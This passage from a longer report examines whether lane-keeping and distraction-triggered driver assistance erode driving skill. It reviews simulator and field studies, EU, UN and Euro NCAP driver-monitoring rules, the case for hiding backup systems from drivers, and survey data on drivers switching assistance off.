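| Constant | 0.34 m | 0.56 m |
| Constant, double strength | 0.27 m | 0.68 m |

Drivers with the strongest guidance steered best while it was on and worst after it stopped. This after-effect was clear, but the after-effect of normal constant guidance was not statistically significant on this measure. Neither band system produced a detectable after-effect. With the simpler band system, drivers were outside the band only 2.8% of the time, so they had been steering for themselves almost throughout. Most of them did not notice that the help had stopped.

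In the bend where the strongest guidance stopped, drivers were on average 3.7 seconds from crossing a line at their closest, compared with 5.2 seconds when the same people drove that bend without any help. The researchers suggested that the after-effects were less dangerous than driving without constant guidance, since the closest approach in ordinary unaided driving averaged about 2.5 seconds. But that figure covers six and a half minutes of driving, while the 3.7-second figure covers only 14 seconds, so a close approach was more likely to be recorded in the longer period.

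Still, the after-effect was brief, and a car 1.8 metres wide would on average have stayed in its lane with about 20 centimetres to spare. The experiment tested only seven minutes of guidance, so it cannot show the effect of years of use. It does support the idea that occasional help leaves drivers better prepared than constant help for the moment when the system fails.

### Glances that stay long after the system has gone

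In *Behavioral Adaptations of Drivers to Autonomous Systems*, Miller (2018) tested a longer exposure and measured the habit of looking away. Forty-eight people made eight simulator drives on three days within a week. Thirty of them drove unaided for about 40 minutes, then with a lane-keeping system for 80, then unaided for another 40. The other 18 drove unaided throughout. In all but the first and last drives, the drivers also did touchscreen tasks, such as finding a contact or changing the temperature.

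Miller compared glances at the screen in the last such drive before the system came on and the first after it was gone.

| Glances at the screen | Lane-keeping group, before | Lane-keeping group, after | Unaided group, before | Unaided group, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share that were long | 22% | 36% | 19% | 19% |
| Average length | 1.54 s | 1.90 s | 1.50 s | 1.50 s |
| Length of the longest tenth, at least | 2.42 s | 3.01 s | 2.26 s | 2.20 s |

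Both groups had got quicker at the tasks, so they spent less total time per task looking at the screen than before. The lane-keeping group had therefore moved to fewer, longer glances. The drivers knew that the system would be off, but they kept looking away as if it were on.

Their steering got worse too. Miller's statistical model implies that they weaved about 16% more than in the matching earlier drive, while the unaided group weaved 9% less. On straight road the increase was about 3 inches (8 cm). Weaving was measured as the spread of the car's position within the lane, which does not accumulate with distance, contrary to Miller's suggestion that the increase could add up to 5 feet over a half-hour drive.

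The final drive, without screen tasks, makes the steering result look less like lost skill. By the same model, the lane-keeping group weaved only about 4% more than in their first drive, while the unaided group weaved 13% less. The lane-keeping group had missed the improvement that the unaided group got from 80 more minutes of steering the simulator.

The longer glances are more worrying because the unaided group's glances barely changed, so practice cannot explain the difference. But Miller measured glances in only one drive after the system was gone, and they may have shortened again within the hour. The groups also differed from the start, since 43% of the lane-keeping group had committed a moving violation in the past five years, compared with 22% of the others. The system also steered all the time, not only when the driver was distracted.

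### People who own these cars

Few studies have directly measured how well long-term users drive without help. The closest evidence is the field experiment by Breyer and colleagues, who secretly switched off lane-keeping support after long use and found that drivers still controlled the car's position well enough.

Some owners report that their driving skills have declined. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2026) interviewed 60 Australian drivers by telephone for *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use*. Some thought they had become worse at braking, steering or parking, and some had lost confidence in their driving generally. The clearest complaints concerned parking sensors and reversing cameras. One man said that when his wife had a loan car without a camera, she "couldn't reverse park properly like she used to."

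That could be skill loss, or an after-effect that would have worn off after a few days with the loan car. Nobody measured how well the drivers parked. A reversing camera also helps every time the driver reverses, so it is more like constant guidance than a system that covers lapses. Nearly three-quarters of the drivers had owned their car for less than two years, and some had hardly used the features they were asked about.

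Measuring owners' driving would not be enough to show whether assistance erodes skill, because people choose their cars. If heavy users of assistance drove badly without it, they might have driven badly before they bought it. In Miller's experiment, the drivers who trusted the lane-keeping system most got worse by the most, but they already had riskier driving habits. The AAA Foundation found opposite effects in its two groups of drivers. One group did more distracting tasks with the automation on, while the other did more when driving manually, possibly because those drivers did not trust the automation.

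Field trials that lend people a car avoid some of this. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial of this kind, but it examines how behaviour changes as people get used to partial automation, and a month is a short time for skills to decline.

Recent evidence on novices is mainly opinion. One of the Australian interviewees thought that new drivers should learn without the systems so that they understand what they need to do themselves. Driving instructors have recommended teaching basic driving first and assistance afterwards. This advice fits the guidance hypothesis, because a novice who always drives with a backup might never acquire a skill that an experienced driver already has.

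### Pilots and endoscopists

Airline pilots have relied on automation for far longer than drivers. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even among those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation flew tended to do worse on these tasks.

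If drivers are like pilots, long use of assistance should weaken their steering less than their hazard perception. But Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for the same pilots, so they could not measure a decline directly. Unlike drivers, pilots also train and requalify regularly. Ben Morrison, one of the Macquarie researchers, points out that a pilot may have several minutes to diagnose a problem, while a driver has seconds. A slightly slower response that is harmless in a cockpit could cause a crash on the road.

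*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared doctors' unaided bowel examinations before and after four Polish centres introduced software that points out possible polyps. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it in the three months after.

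A fall of six percentage points in three months among experienced doctors is alarming if the software caused it, but something else may have changed, such as the mix of patients. Software that helps doctors find growths should have raised the rate, yet the rate in the 734 examinations done with it was 25.3%, which is also lower than before. The doctors were busier too, with 1,382 examinations in the second period. Even if the fall was real, Budzyń and colleagues could not tell whether it would have lasted after a few weeks without the software.

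Comparing doctors with drivers is useful mainly for hazard perception, because finding a growth and spotting a pedestrian both depend on active searching. But the software monitored every examination. A system equivalent to distraction-triggered assistance would have stayed silent while the doctor was searching properly.

### Does a backup keep drivers in practice?

The argument for backup automation is that the human still does most of the driving. In the Delft simulator, the machine steered 22% of the time, even though drivers repeatedly changed a CD. Someone distracted for 5% of an ordinary journey would keep at least 95% of their steering practice and spend as long searching for hazards as before. If skills fade from lack of use, steering and searching for hazards should hardly fade.

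For ordinary steering, a backup resembles help given only outside a tolerance band. But drivers practise timing their glances only when they look away, which is when the system acts. It corrects nearly every glance that goes wrong, so its help there is closer to the block that stopped the lever at the target.

Suppose a hypothetical driver takes 20 long glances away from the road each week, and one in a hundred ends in a scare, such as looking up to find the car on the lane line. The driver has a scare about every five weeks. If a backup system prevents nine in ten of these, the driver has one about every 50 weeks. A new driver might then get only one reminder that a three-second glance is too long during the whole first year, when habits are forming.

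The objection holds only if drivers learn from scares. Some seem to learn little from them, like the three people in the study by Svärd and colleagues who kept drifting out of their lanes. Learning from scares is also dangerous, because some of them are crashes.

A backup prevents the scare that might have taught the driver to pay attention, but it could give each lapse a safer consequence, such as a distinct push on the wheel or a list of interventions after the drive. SAVE-IT's reports after each drive led people to brake sooner, but not to look away less. A backup designed to go unnoticed provides no such feedback. The objection that drivers lose skill is therefore stronger than the case for the backup when it comes to glance habits, at least if the backup is silent, but the case for the backup is stronger when it comes to steering.

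### An experiment that could decide

A carmaker could test this by lending the same model to several hundred drivers for a year and assigning the software at random, so that differences between people who buy different cars wouldn't skew the results. One group would have no steering help, another would have a silent backup, a third would have a backup that makes each intervention obvious, and a fourth would have constant lane-centring. Every car would keep automatic emergency braking.

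All the drivers would take the same simulator test without assistance before the year began and on the day it ended. The test would score steering, hazard perception and glances at a screen separately. Drivers would repeat it after an hour of unaided driving, when any after-effect should have faded, and again after a month. A deficit that remained after a month would be skill loss.

If practice is enough to preserve skill, both backup groups should match the unaided group on every measure, and only the lane-centring group should do worse. If drivers also need to feel the consequences of looking away, the silent-backup group should steer and spot hazards normally but take longer glances away from the road. The group with obvious interventions should show a smaller increase in glance length, or none.

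The experiment would have to be much larger than Miller's. In Miller's, the standard deviation between drivers in the share of long glances was roughly 18 percentage points, so the new experiment would need about 200 drivers in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference. Accounting for each driver's own earlier score would reduce that number. Newly licensed drivers would need a separate trial, because their skills should improve over the year. A backup could slow that improvement without making anyone worse than at the start, which may be what happened to steering in Miller's lane-keeping group.

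## What do the rules and the cars on sale do?

Regulators and carmakers have gone ahead without such an experiment. Since 7 July 2026, every new car, van, lorry and bus sold in the European Union has had to warn a driver who looks down for too long, but the rule does not require the car to steer or brake. The main pressure to go further comes from Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, which since January 2026 has awarded more points for assistance that responds to distraction than for warnings about it.

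### Europe's compulsory warning

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) of 13.7.2023* (2023) applied the requirement to newly approved models from July 2024 and to all new vehicles two years later. The standard covered only long visual distraction, which the Commission considered attainable given that drivers vary widely and the technology was immature.

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) set the technical limits. From 20 km/h, the car must warn the driver after at most 6 seconds of looking down. From 50 km/h, the limit is 3.5 seconds.

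| Speed | Longest look before a warning | Distance covered in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 6 s | 33 m |
| 49 km/h | 6 s | 82 m |
| 50 km/h | 3.5 s | 49 m |
| 70 km/h | 3.5 s | 68 m |
| 130 km/h | 3.5 s | 126 m |

Carmakers may warn sooner, and they may add 1.5 seconds to either limit in conditions they have declared difficult for the system. For comparison, the backup in the Delft simulator took over after 1.5 seconds.

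The rules require a warning only when the driver is looking more than 30 degrees below eye level, an area that includes the lap, the footwell and the lower dashboard. They exclude the windows, a 10-degree margin around them, and anything more than 55 degrees to the left or right. The system therefore need not warn a driver who turns round to talk to a child in the back or holds a phone up against the windscreen. It also need not warn a driver who is reading a screen mounted high on the dashboard, unless the carmaker chooses to include that area.

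The timer measures a single look. A flicker of the eyes must not restart it, but the carmaker sets the maximum length of a flicker, which must be at least 50 milliseconds, so a car can legally restart the count after a half-second look at the road. In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver's longest look at the screen was 1.6 seconds, so the EU limits would not have required a warning in that time. The Commission plans to adopt further requirements by July 2027, covering repeated short glances, mental distraction and body movements such as looking to the rear.

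The warning must combine a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both. It may intensify until the driver looks up. Carmakers may adapt it to the road, the weather or the driver's earlier behaviour, and hold it back while another system is warning of imminent danger.

Carmakers must let drivers switch off either the warning or the whole system, but can choose which to offer. Whatever the driver switches off comes back on the next time the car starts. The system may also switch itself off while supervised automation is running, if that automation has its own driver monitoring. In a car with a system like BlueCruise, the warnings the driver hears then depend on how good that other monitoring is.

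### An easy test to pass

To approve a model, testers have at least one person stare at up to 14 places in the cabin, such as the left knee, the glovebox and the gear shifter. They test each place once at 20 to 35 km/h and once at 50 to 65 km/h. If the car gives no warning, they repeat the test up to twice, and the car fails only if it gives no warning all three times.

A fairly unreliable monitor can pass this test. Suppose a system misses one long look in five, at random. It will miss three looks in a row at the same place 0.8% of the time, so it has about an 80% chance of passing all 28 combinations of place and speed. A system that misses one in ten has a 97% chance. Real misses are probably less random. For example, a camera that cannot see the driver's eyes when they look at the glovebox will miss every look there, and the test is better at catching such faults.

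By default, the test driver wears no glasses, hat or mask and has no facial hair except eyebrows. Carmakers must separately submit evidence that the system works for a representative part of the driving population.

The rule requires the system to be designed to minimise false alarms, but it sets no maximum rate, and the test does not measure them. In Carscoops' *Every New Car In Europe Now Spies On Your Face*, Thanos Pappas reports that reviewers already complain that driver monitors mistake normal blinking and head movements for drowsiness. The drowsiness warning is separate from the distraction alert, but a driver annoyed by one may well switch off both.

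### What happens to the pictures

The EU rule lets carmakers use any technology that detects when the driver looks away for a long time. Collision Repair Mag's *Eyes On* points out that the rule does not require a camera, contrary to some press accounts. In practice, a system that must determine where the driver is looking will usually have a camera.

The system must not identify the driver from their face or other biometric data. It may continuously record and keep only the data it needs to work, and it must operate within a "closed-loop system", a phrase the annexes do not define. EU data protection law also applies.

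According to Pappas, privacy advocates object that regulators have not set up independent audits of carmakers' compliance. He also reports that Volvo acknowledged processing driver-monitoring data on external cloud servers, which he says contradicts the closed-loop requirement. His source is the newsletter Risky Business, which cited the Belgian broadcaster VRT. Whether such processing breaks the rule depends on what the servers do with the data and how regulators interpret "closed-loop," which the rule does not define.

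The same approach may spread beyond the EU. In March 2026 a United Nations forum adopted a distraction-warning regulation based on the EU's, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

### The UN rules on supervised automation

Different rules apply once the car is steering and controlling its speed. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets out these rules for Level 2 automation, which it calls driver control assistance systems. It took effect in September 2024.

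The regulation requires that drivers can safely override the system or switch it off at any time. They can override it by moving the steering wheel, brake, accelerator or transmission control. They must also be able to cope with whatever the system does, allowing for reaction time. One way to ensure this is to limit how hard the system can steer. To stay in its lane, a car may accelerate sideways at no more than 3 metres per second squared, about what a driver feels at 70 km/h in a bend with a radius of 126 metres. Another limit keeps that acceleration from building up too abruptly.

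The system must check that the driver's hands are on the wheel, that their eyes are on the road, or both. If the driver seems disengaged, the car gives distinct, escalating warnings. While a warning is active, the car may not begin a new manoeuvre, such as a lane change. If the driver still does not respond, the car must stop safely, using a function governed by the older UN Regulation 79. A car that can change lanes by itself on a motorway must also be able to move to a slower or emergency lane during that stop, where possible and safe.

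Under Regulation 171, a car cannot simply switch off its assistance when a driver ignores every warning. It must also avoid suddenly withdrawing steering support if it reaches the limit of what it can handle and starts to drift over a lane marking while the driver is not steering. These requirements reduce the risk that supervised automation hands the steering to a driver who is looking away.

Regulation 171 covers systems that control steering and speed "on a sustained basis", so it does not cover backup automation that only steers briefly when the car nears the edge of the lane. A backup that took over for the full length of every long glance away from the road would be harder to classify. If it counted as sustained assistance, its makers would have to design it to keep the driver engaged and explain to regulators why it starts working when the driver stops paying attention.

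UNECE acknowledges that these monitors look for physical signs and cannot directly detect a driver whose mind is elsewhere. In January 2026 a UNECE working party nevertheless endorsed rules that would let cars overtake without the driver's explicit confirmation. Drivers could take their hands off the wheel on motorways but would have to keep them on it elsewhere. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, calls the technology risky in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026).

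GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a 02 series of amendments* (2026) lists better detection of disengaged drivers and new warning strategies among the same changes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Norway's delegate welcomed the monitoring but worried that the other changes would bring assisted driving too close to full automation. The working party sent the draft to a vote scheduled for June 2026. By April it had also received a separate proposal to let cars operate without prompting drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

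### Points for help that depends on attention

Carmakers design for Euro NCAP's ratings, although Euro NCAP cannot ban a car. Its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) offers 25 points for driver monitoring, 15 of them for distraction. The distraction points divide as follows, with the protocol's individual scores added together.

| Type of distraction | Warning the driver | Earlier collision warning or braking | Stronger lane support | Total |
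|---|---|---|---|---|
| One long look away | 1.5 | 2.8 | 0.7 | 5 |
| Repeated short looks | 1.5 | 2.8 | 0.7 | 5 |
| Phone use | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 5 |
| All | 5.5 | 7.6 | 1.9 | 15 |

A car that only warns the driver can therefore earn little more than a third of the points for distraction. The other 10 points are for detecting drivers who are impaired, asleep or unresponsive, and 8 of those also require the car to do more than warn.

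Carmakers earn no points for warning a driver who is looking at the mirrors or instruments, but they do earn points for changing the assistance during those looks. This gives them a reason to make the car brake sooner, without sounding a warning, while the driver checks a mirror.

Euro NCAP defines distraction more broadly than the EU does. It counts a single look away of 3 to 4 seconds as a long distraction, including looks at a passenger or out of a side window. It also counts short looks once they add up to 10 seconds within a 30-second period, although carmakers may use other methods. A monitor built to this definition should have flagged the San Antonio driver, who looked away for at least 14 of his last 30 seconds.

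Euro NCAP also requires the monitor to work for a wider range of people than the EU test driver represents. It must cover ages 16 to 80, all skin tones, eyelid openings from 6 to 12 millimetres, beards, face masks, and light from bright day to near darkness. It does not have to work through dark sunglasses, but if they stop it from working, the car must tell the driver within ten seconds. Carmakers provide their own evidence for most of these requirements, and laboratories spot-check it.

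### Less help for attentive drivers

The protocols reward carmakers for helping distracted drivers sooner, and they also let carmakers help attentive drivers less.

For collisions, the warning or automatic braking must come at least 0.2 seconds earlier for a distracted driver. This change is small compared with that in SAVE-IT, which moved its warning by up to three seconds, but it can matter. At 70 km/h, a car covers 3.9 metres in 0.2 seconds. If it brakes at 8 metres per second squared but starts 3.9 metres too late to stop, it hits the obstacle at about 28 km/h.

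Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2026) allows a car to warn an attentive driver later in the standard tests with a stationary or slower vehicle ahead. In the harder versions of the tests, some of which involve pedestrians and cyclists, the car may suppress its response entirely if the driver is attentive. To qualify for these allowances, a car must score more than half of the available points for adjusting its collision response to distraction, and it must also adjust to drowsiness and sleep.

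Laboratories then test the car with a distracted driver or with the monitor covered, so the score measures the help a distracted driver would get. An attentive driver in the same car may get less. That is reasonable only if attentive drivers gain nothing from the help, which the experiment by John Lee and others gives some reason to doubt.

The approach to lane-keeping is more cautious. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Lane Departure Collisions* (2026) gives 3 points for what it calls a Driver State Link. The car may weaken or suppress its steering correction only if three conditions hold:

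- the driver is watching the road and unimpaired
- the driver's inputs suggest that they mean to leave the lane
- the car is not heading for the road edge or for oncoming or overtaking traffic.

Because the driver must show a sign of intention before support is reduced, a daydreamer who drifts without steering still gets full support, unlike with SAVE-IT's lane warning.

The link also fails in the safer direction. If the monitor can no longer determine the driver's state, lane support must return to full strength within a second. A driver in dark glasses would then get ordinary lane-keeping assistance, with its usual annoyances, but would not lose protection. (If the monitor can still follow the head but not the eyes, the car may keep the weaker setting by judging the driver's intention from other signs, provided it tells the driver.)

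### Overruling the car

Euro NCAP requires that drivers can override any steering intervention by the lane support system. In its test, holding the wheel against the correction must take no more than 3 newton-metres of torque, plus a provisional allowance of 0.5. Saito's system has the same 3 newton-metre limit.

However, the protocol permits a higher torque for a distracted driver and gives no figure for it. A driver whom the monitor wrongly judges distracted may have to push harder on the wheel to avoid a pothole than one judged attentive. This is a milder form of the problem with Nguyen and colleagues' controller.

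Drivers can resist a push from the car, but they cannot correct its assessment of whether they are distracted. Euro NCAP does not allow them to restore normal sensitivity by hand or to adjust how readily the monitor detects distraction. They can switch the monitor off, but this must take more than a single brief button press, and the monitor must come back on for the next journey.

Warnings are easier to silence than interventions. If a car does both, its maker may let the driver turn off distraction warnings for the rest of the journey by acknowledging the first one, while the interventions continue. This could make the system more tolerable, but it also makes it more like a silent backup, which might lead drivers to look away from the road for longer.

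A carmaker can lose Euro NCAP points for a feature that annoys drivers. Every car that Euro NCAP assesses is also driven on public roads, and the *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) allows Euro NCAP to withhold the points for a feature that drivers would find seriously unacceptable. The EU test has no comparable rule.

### One long look at a phone

Suppose a driver at 70 km/h looks down at a phone in their lap and does not look up. A car that earns all the relevant points would respond in roughly the following sequence.

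| Time since the driver looked down | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Within 1 s | Prepares to warn or brake at least 0.2 s earlier if a collision threatens |
| During the first 4 s | Restores full lane support early enough to prevent a drift out of the lane |
| 3 to 4 s | Shows a warning and adds a sound or vibration |
| 6 to 7 s | Can classify the driver as unresponsive and give a further warning |
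| By about 12 s | Starts an emergency manoeuvre, keeping its lane and its distance from traffic while slowing to a stop or below 10 km/h |

In 12 seconds, the car travels about 230 metres. If the driver looks up after a short glance, the car keeps its higher sensitivity until they have watched the road for at least one second. After a long distraction, it waits at least two seconds from the end of the distracted state before returning to normal sensitivity. This delay burdens the driver much less than the 4.5-second wait in the Delft simulator, because the driver is steering throughout and only the car's readiness to intervene has changed.

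This assistance is triggered by distraction, but until the emergency manoeuvre, the car steers or brakes only if there is also some danger on the road. A car earns no points for taking over the steering when the driver glances down on a clear, straight road.

### The United States

US rules have focused on imminent crashes and drunk drivers. In April 2024, the road safety agency NHTSA issued a standard that requires most new cars to have automatic emergency braking by September 2029. These cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph (100 km/h), wherever the driver is looking.

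A 2021 infrastructure law also requires NHTSA to mandate technology that passively detects impaired drivers and can "prevent or limit" the car's operation. NHTSA missed the November 2024 deadline for the standard and did not issue one in 2025. Because the law gives carmakers at least two years after the final standard, Pappas's prediction that driver monitoring will be mandatory in new US cars by 2027 looks too early.

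Opponents call the technology a "kill switch". In November 2023 the House of Representatives voted 229 to 201 against an attempt by the Republican Thomas Massie to block its funding. The law envisages cars that can prevent a person from driving, so a false alarm could strand someone who is sober. It does not give the police or anyone else remote control of the car, contrary to what some critics have suggested. The law is about impairment and does not require cars to respond to a driver who is merely looking at a phone.

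The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, publishes the nearest US equivalent to Euro NCAP's scores for supervised automation. It rates how well a system monitors the driver, how it escalates its reminders, what it does if the driver never responds, and whether the driver can steer along with the system without switching it off. The first ratings, in March 2024, were poor for 11 of the 14 systems, marginal for two and acceptable for one.

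### What carmakers reveal

Volvo and Polestar cars already adjust their assistance to the driver's attention, according to TechRadar's *Sick of annoying car safety warning systems?*. They continuously track the driver's eyes and head, estimate how well the driver is concentrating, and change the sensitivity of the assistance to match. The article gives neither the length of glance that triggers the change nor how much earlier the car then acts, so it is unclear how closely these systems resemble the ones researchers have tested.

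To get a system approved under the EU rule, carmakers must list every input it uses to measure distraction. Only the approval authority and its testers see the list, and they may use it only to verify the system. The testers may not share details of any secondary measures, even with the authority. Carmakers may publish all of this information themselves.

Crash investigations sometimes reveal how a car's driver monitoring works. The NTSB's report on the BlueCruise crashes disclosed how short a look at the road restarted Ford's timer. This determined how long the car would let a driver keep looking at a screen, but a buyer comparing cars in a showroom had no practical way to find it out.

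## What should drivers be told, and what should they be free to switch off?

Carmakers reveal little about their driver monitors, and some researchers would go further and hide the whole backup from drivers, for safety's sake.

### The case for a hidden backup

Cabrall and colleagues argue that people will find it harder to misuse a system they do not know about, because they cannot knowingly rely on it. A display that reports a lapse in attention also gives a distracted driver one more thing to look at. Cabrall and colleagues quote Phil Glyn-Davies, then head of safety at Jaguar Land Rover, who thinks drivers should not be aware of the best active safety systems.

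Reinmüller's experiments offer some support, because drivers who never learned when to expect a stronger signal were not slowed by its absence. In the Delft experiment, drivers looked away about as much whether or not they could see the backup working, which weakens the paper's conclusion that hiding it removed a risk of misuse. The experiment also could not show whether people would accept a hidden backup, because only drivers with a visible one rated their satisfaction with it.

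Glyn-Davies's remark is consistent with telling drivers about the assistance. Few people will notice a car braking 0.2 seconds earlier for a distracted driver, even if the manual describes the feature.

### What secrecy would cost

Drivers who don't know about a backup cannot agree to it, refuse it or ask how it works. Supporters of hidden backups could reply that nobody consents to each routine in a car's braking software, and that anyone who buys a modern car accepts that it will intervene to prevent crashes. This is a fair defence of small changes in timing, but it is much less convincing for a system that films the driver's face and can turn the wheel against the driver's hands.

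Drivers may also credit themselves for corrections the system made. Suppose 10 of a driver's next 100 long glances would let the car drift over the lane line, and a hidden backup prevents nine of them. The driver sees one bad result and concludes that long glances go wrong 1% of the time, when without help the figure would be 10%. A driver who knows about the backup can at least allow for it when judging the risk.

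Drivers who aren't told about a backup may therefore become overconfident in their own driving instead of over-relying on the car, and they would carry that overconfidence to their next car. But knowing about a system doesn't fully protect drivers either. The drivers in Miller's study knew that their lane-keeping system was off and still took longer glances than before they had used it. Nobody has compared hidden and disclosed backups over months of driving.

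Drivers may also be confused when the wheel moves. The British consumer group Which? interviewed Eileen, a 75-year-old whose Hyundai corrected her steering as she crossed the centre line to get past parked cars. She found it terrifying to feel the wheel spin and the car begin to swerve. Eileen knew her car had such a system, but a driver who didn't might reasonably suspect a mechanical fault and would not know there was anything to override.

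A carmaker could not keep such a system secret for long. Reviewers, mechanics and crash investigators would find it, and drivers might then wrongly assume that every car had one.

### Explaining it at purchase and showing nothing on the road

A possible compromise is to explain the backup when someone buys the car but display nothing while it works. The buyer can then consent to it and understand why the wheel moves. Drivers also don't see the kind of live display that led people to look away more in the experiment by Reinmueller and colleagues.

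The driver is often not the person who bought the vehicle new. According to the AAA Foundation's *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), used vehicles make up most US passenger vehicle sales, and other people rent or borrow their cars. Lorry drivers often use vehicles that their employers chose. ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) reports that, of more than 500 German lorry drivers surveyed, about 32% had received no briefing on their assistance systems and 45% had relied on informal instructions from colleagues.

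Even new-car buyers may not get a good explanation. Haghani, Vij and colleagues (2025), in *Driver assist technology saves lives*, report that many sales staff have limited training in these systems, and that the same feature can have a dozen or more names across brands. Misunderstandings can also survive ownership. According to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, most owners of cars with supervised automation believe that they can steer a little without switching it off, whether or not their car allows it. (IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety.)

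Ignacio Alvarez, research chief at the brake maker Brembo, also wants carmakers to make clear what their systems can and cannot do, according to Reuters' *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety, survey finds* (2026). In an Australian survey published in August 2026, 72% of drivers said they would benefit from more information or instruction. The same project found that one test drive with an instructor made people more trusting of the systems and more willing to use them, according to Insurance News' *Call for driver training as high-tech safety features prove a turn-off*.

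Drivers can trust a system more without understanding it better. A good lesson on a backup system would also show them when it fails, for example by having them wear dark glasses. Supporters of secrecy can fairly answer that any explanation leads drivers to expect help, and in Reinmueller and Steinhauser's experiment that expectation did harm when the help did not come.

The compromise also leaves drivers unable to tell whether the backup is working today. A better version would alert them only when the monitor can't detect their eyes, as Euro NCAP already requires. After the trip, it could list every correction the car made, so that drivers could not mistake the car's steering for their own. These measures would reveal little about how long a driver can safely look away, although drivers who study the list could still work out the threshold after the drive.

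### How many drivers switch the help off?

People who know about a system can also reject it. For *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2024), observers checked the settings of 2,384 cars that owners brought to ten dealerships around Washington, DC, in 2023. Lane systems were on in 87% of the cars, up from 51% in a similar check in 2016. Steering help was on in 76% of the cars, and about 11% gave only warnings.

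About two-thirds of the cars were Mazdas and Volvos, whose owners seldom turn lane systems off, so 87% is probably too high for US cars generally. But use also rose within each of the Ford, Honda and Volvo brands.

Surveys elsewhere give very different figures. Which? surveyed 1,561 UK car owners in January 2025. Carscoops reports a summer 2026 survey of 1,350 UK motorists that a car dealership group commissioned. Klingegård and Larsson recruited Swedish drivers through Facebook in 2021 for *System limitation experiences by Swedish drivers using ACC and LKA*.

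| Source | What it counted | Lane-keeping | Emergency braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cox and colleagues, US | Cars with the system off | 13% | 7% |
| Which?, UK | Drivers who switch it off at least sometimes | 42% | 34% |
| Carscoops, UK | Drivers who avoid or disable it | 18% | 21% |
| ETSC, German lorry drivers | Drivers who switch it off | 56% | 5% |
| Klingegård and Larsson, Sweden | Owners who have it but do not use it | 28% | 4% |

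Much of the variation comes from what each source counted. The Which? figure includes drivers who switch lane-keeping off for one narrow road, but they might well have it on when their car is at a dealership. Cox and colleagues also studied only systems that remember their last setting, which left just 293 cars for emergency braking.

The newest large survey, conducted in Australia by the insurer IAG and Queensland University of Technology, covered 2,024 drivers of cars with assistance systems. Almost half regularly turned features off. Insurance Business' *New IAG study* reports that 60% turn the technology off, which may include people who do so only occasionally. In 2025 another Australian insurer, AAMI, found that only one in five drivers had disabled any safety feature. Of those, 45% had turned down or switched off lane systems, or about 9% of all drivers surveyed.

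Fewer sources cover attention monitoring. In the UK, 32% of drivers told Which? that they had switched it off. *Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system* (Cox, Teoh and Cicchino, 2025) reports on a survey of 3,475 US owners. About 87% drove with the camera system on most or all of the time, and only 4% had turned it off in their personal settings. However, only 1.7% of the owners Subaru invited completed the survey, and they may not be typical.

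### Why they switch it off

Drivers most often switch assistance features off because they find them annoying. In AAMI's survey, 69% of those who had disabled a feature called it annoying, distracting or too sensitive, while 23% said they did not need it and 13% did not trust it. The 4% of Subaru owners who had turned the monitor off mostly blamed too many alerts.

Some of the alerts that annoy drivers are correct. When Subaru owners described alerts that had come when they believed they were not distracted, 52% said they had been changing lanes, which a good monitor should recognise. But 37% said they had been adjusting or looking at the navigation, radio or climate controls, which the system is supposed to catch. A better explanation would help with the alerts about using the controls, but not with those during lane changes.

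Loss of control matters more for steering. The Australian researchers found that drivers resisted lane-keeping and automatic braking more than blind-spot and collision warnings. Haghani and colleagues report safety tests in which some cars steered abruptly and were hard to override. In the US, though, drivers in 2016 were 35% more likely to leave lane systems on if the systems could steer as well as warn. A later analysis found that the systems people left on tended to steer earlier and prevent more drifts. Drivers may therefore object less to steering help itself than to help that is clumsy or resists their own steering.

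Drivers also judge a system by the moments when they notice it. Thatcham Research, which assesses cars for insurers, tested speed limit displays at the places where the limit changes. Doyle (2026) reports in *Drivers are turning off safety systems because they don't trust them* that the worst car was wrong at about one change in four and the best at about one in ten. Official tests measure accuracy over the whole distance, which makes the same system look better. A backup that acts only when the driver is distracted could have a similar problem. It may correctly do nothing for hours, but if half of its few interventions are wrong, the driver will remember it as wrong half the time.

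### Four kinds of off switch

A carmaker can let the driver switch a system off for good, switch it off until the car is next started, or adjust its sensitivity, or it can offer none of these options. The choice affects each sense of the driver's autonomy differently.

| Design | Control in the moment | Choice in advance | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent off switch | Complete while it is off | Widest | Clear to the person who set it, but perhaps not to the next driver |
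| Back on at each start | Complete for one trip | Drivers must repeat it every trip | Every trip starts in the same state |
| Adjustable sensitivity | Fewer unwanted pushes | A choice of degree | Harder to predict when it will act |
| No switch | Depends on the override | None | Simplest, because it is always on |

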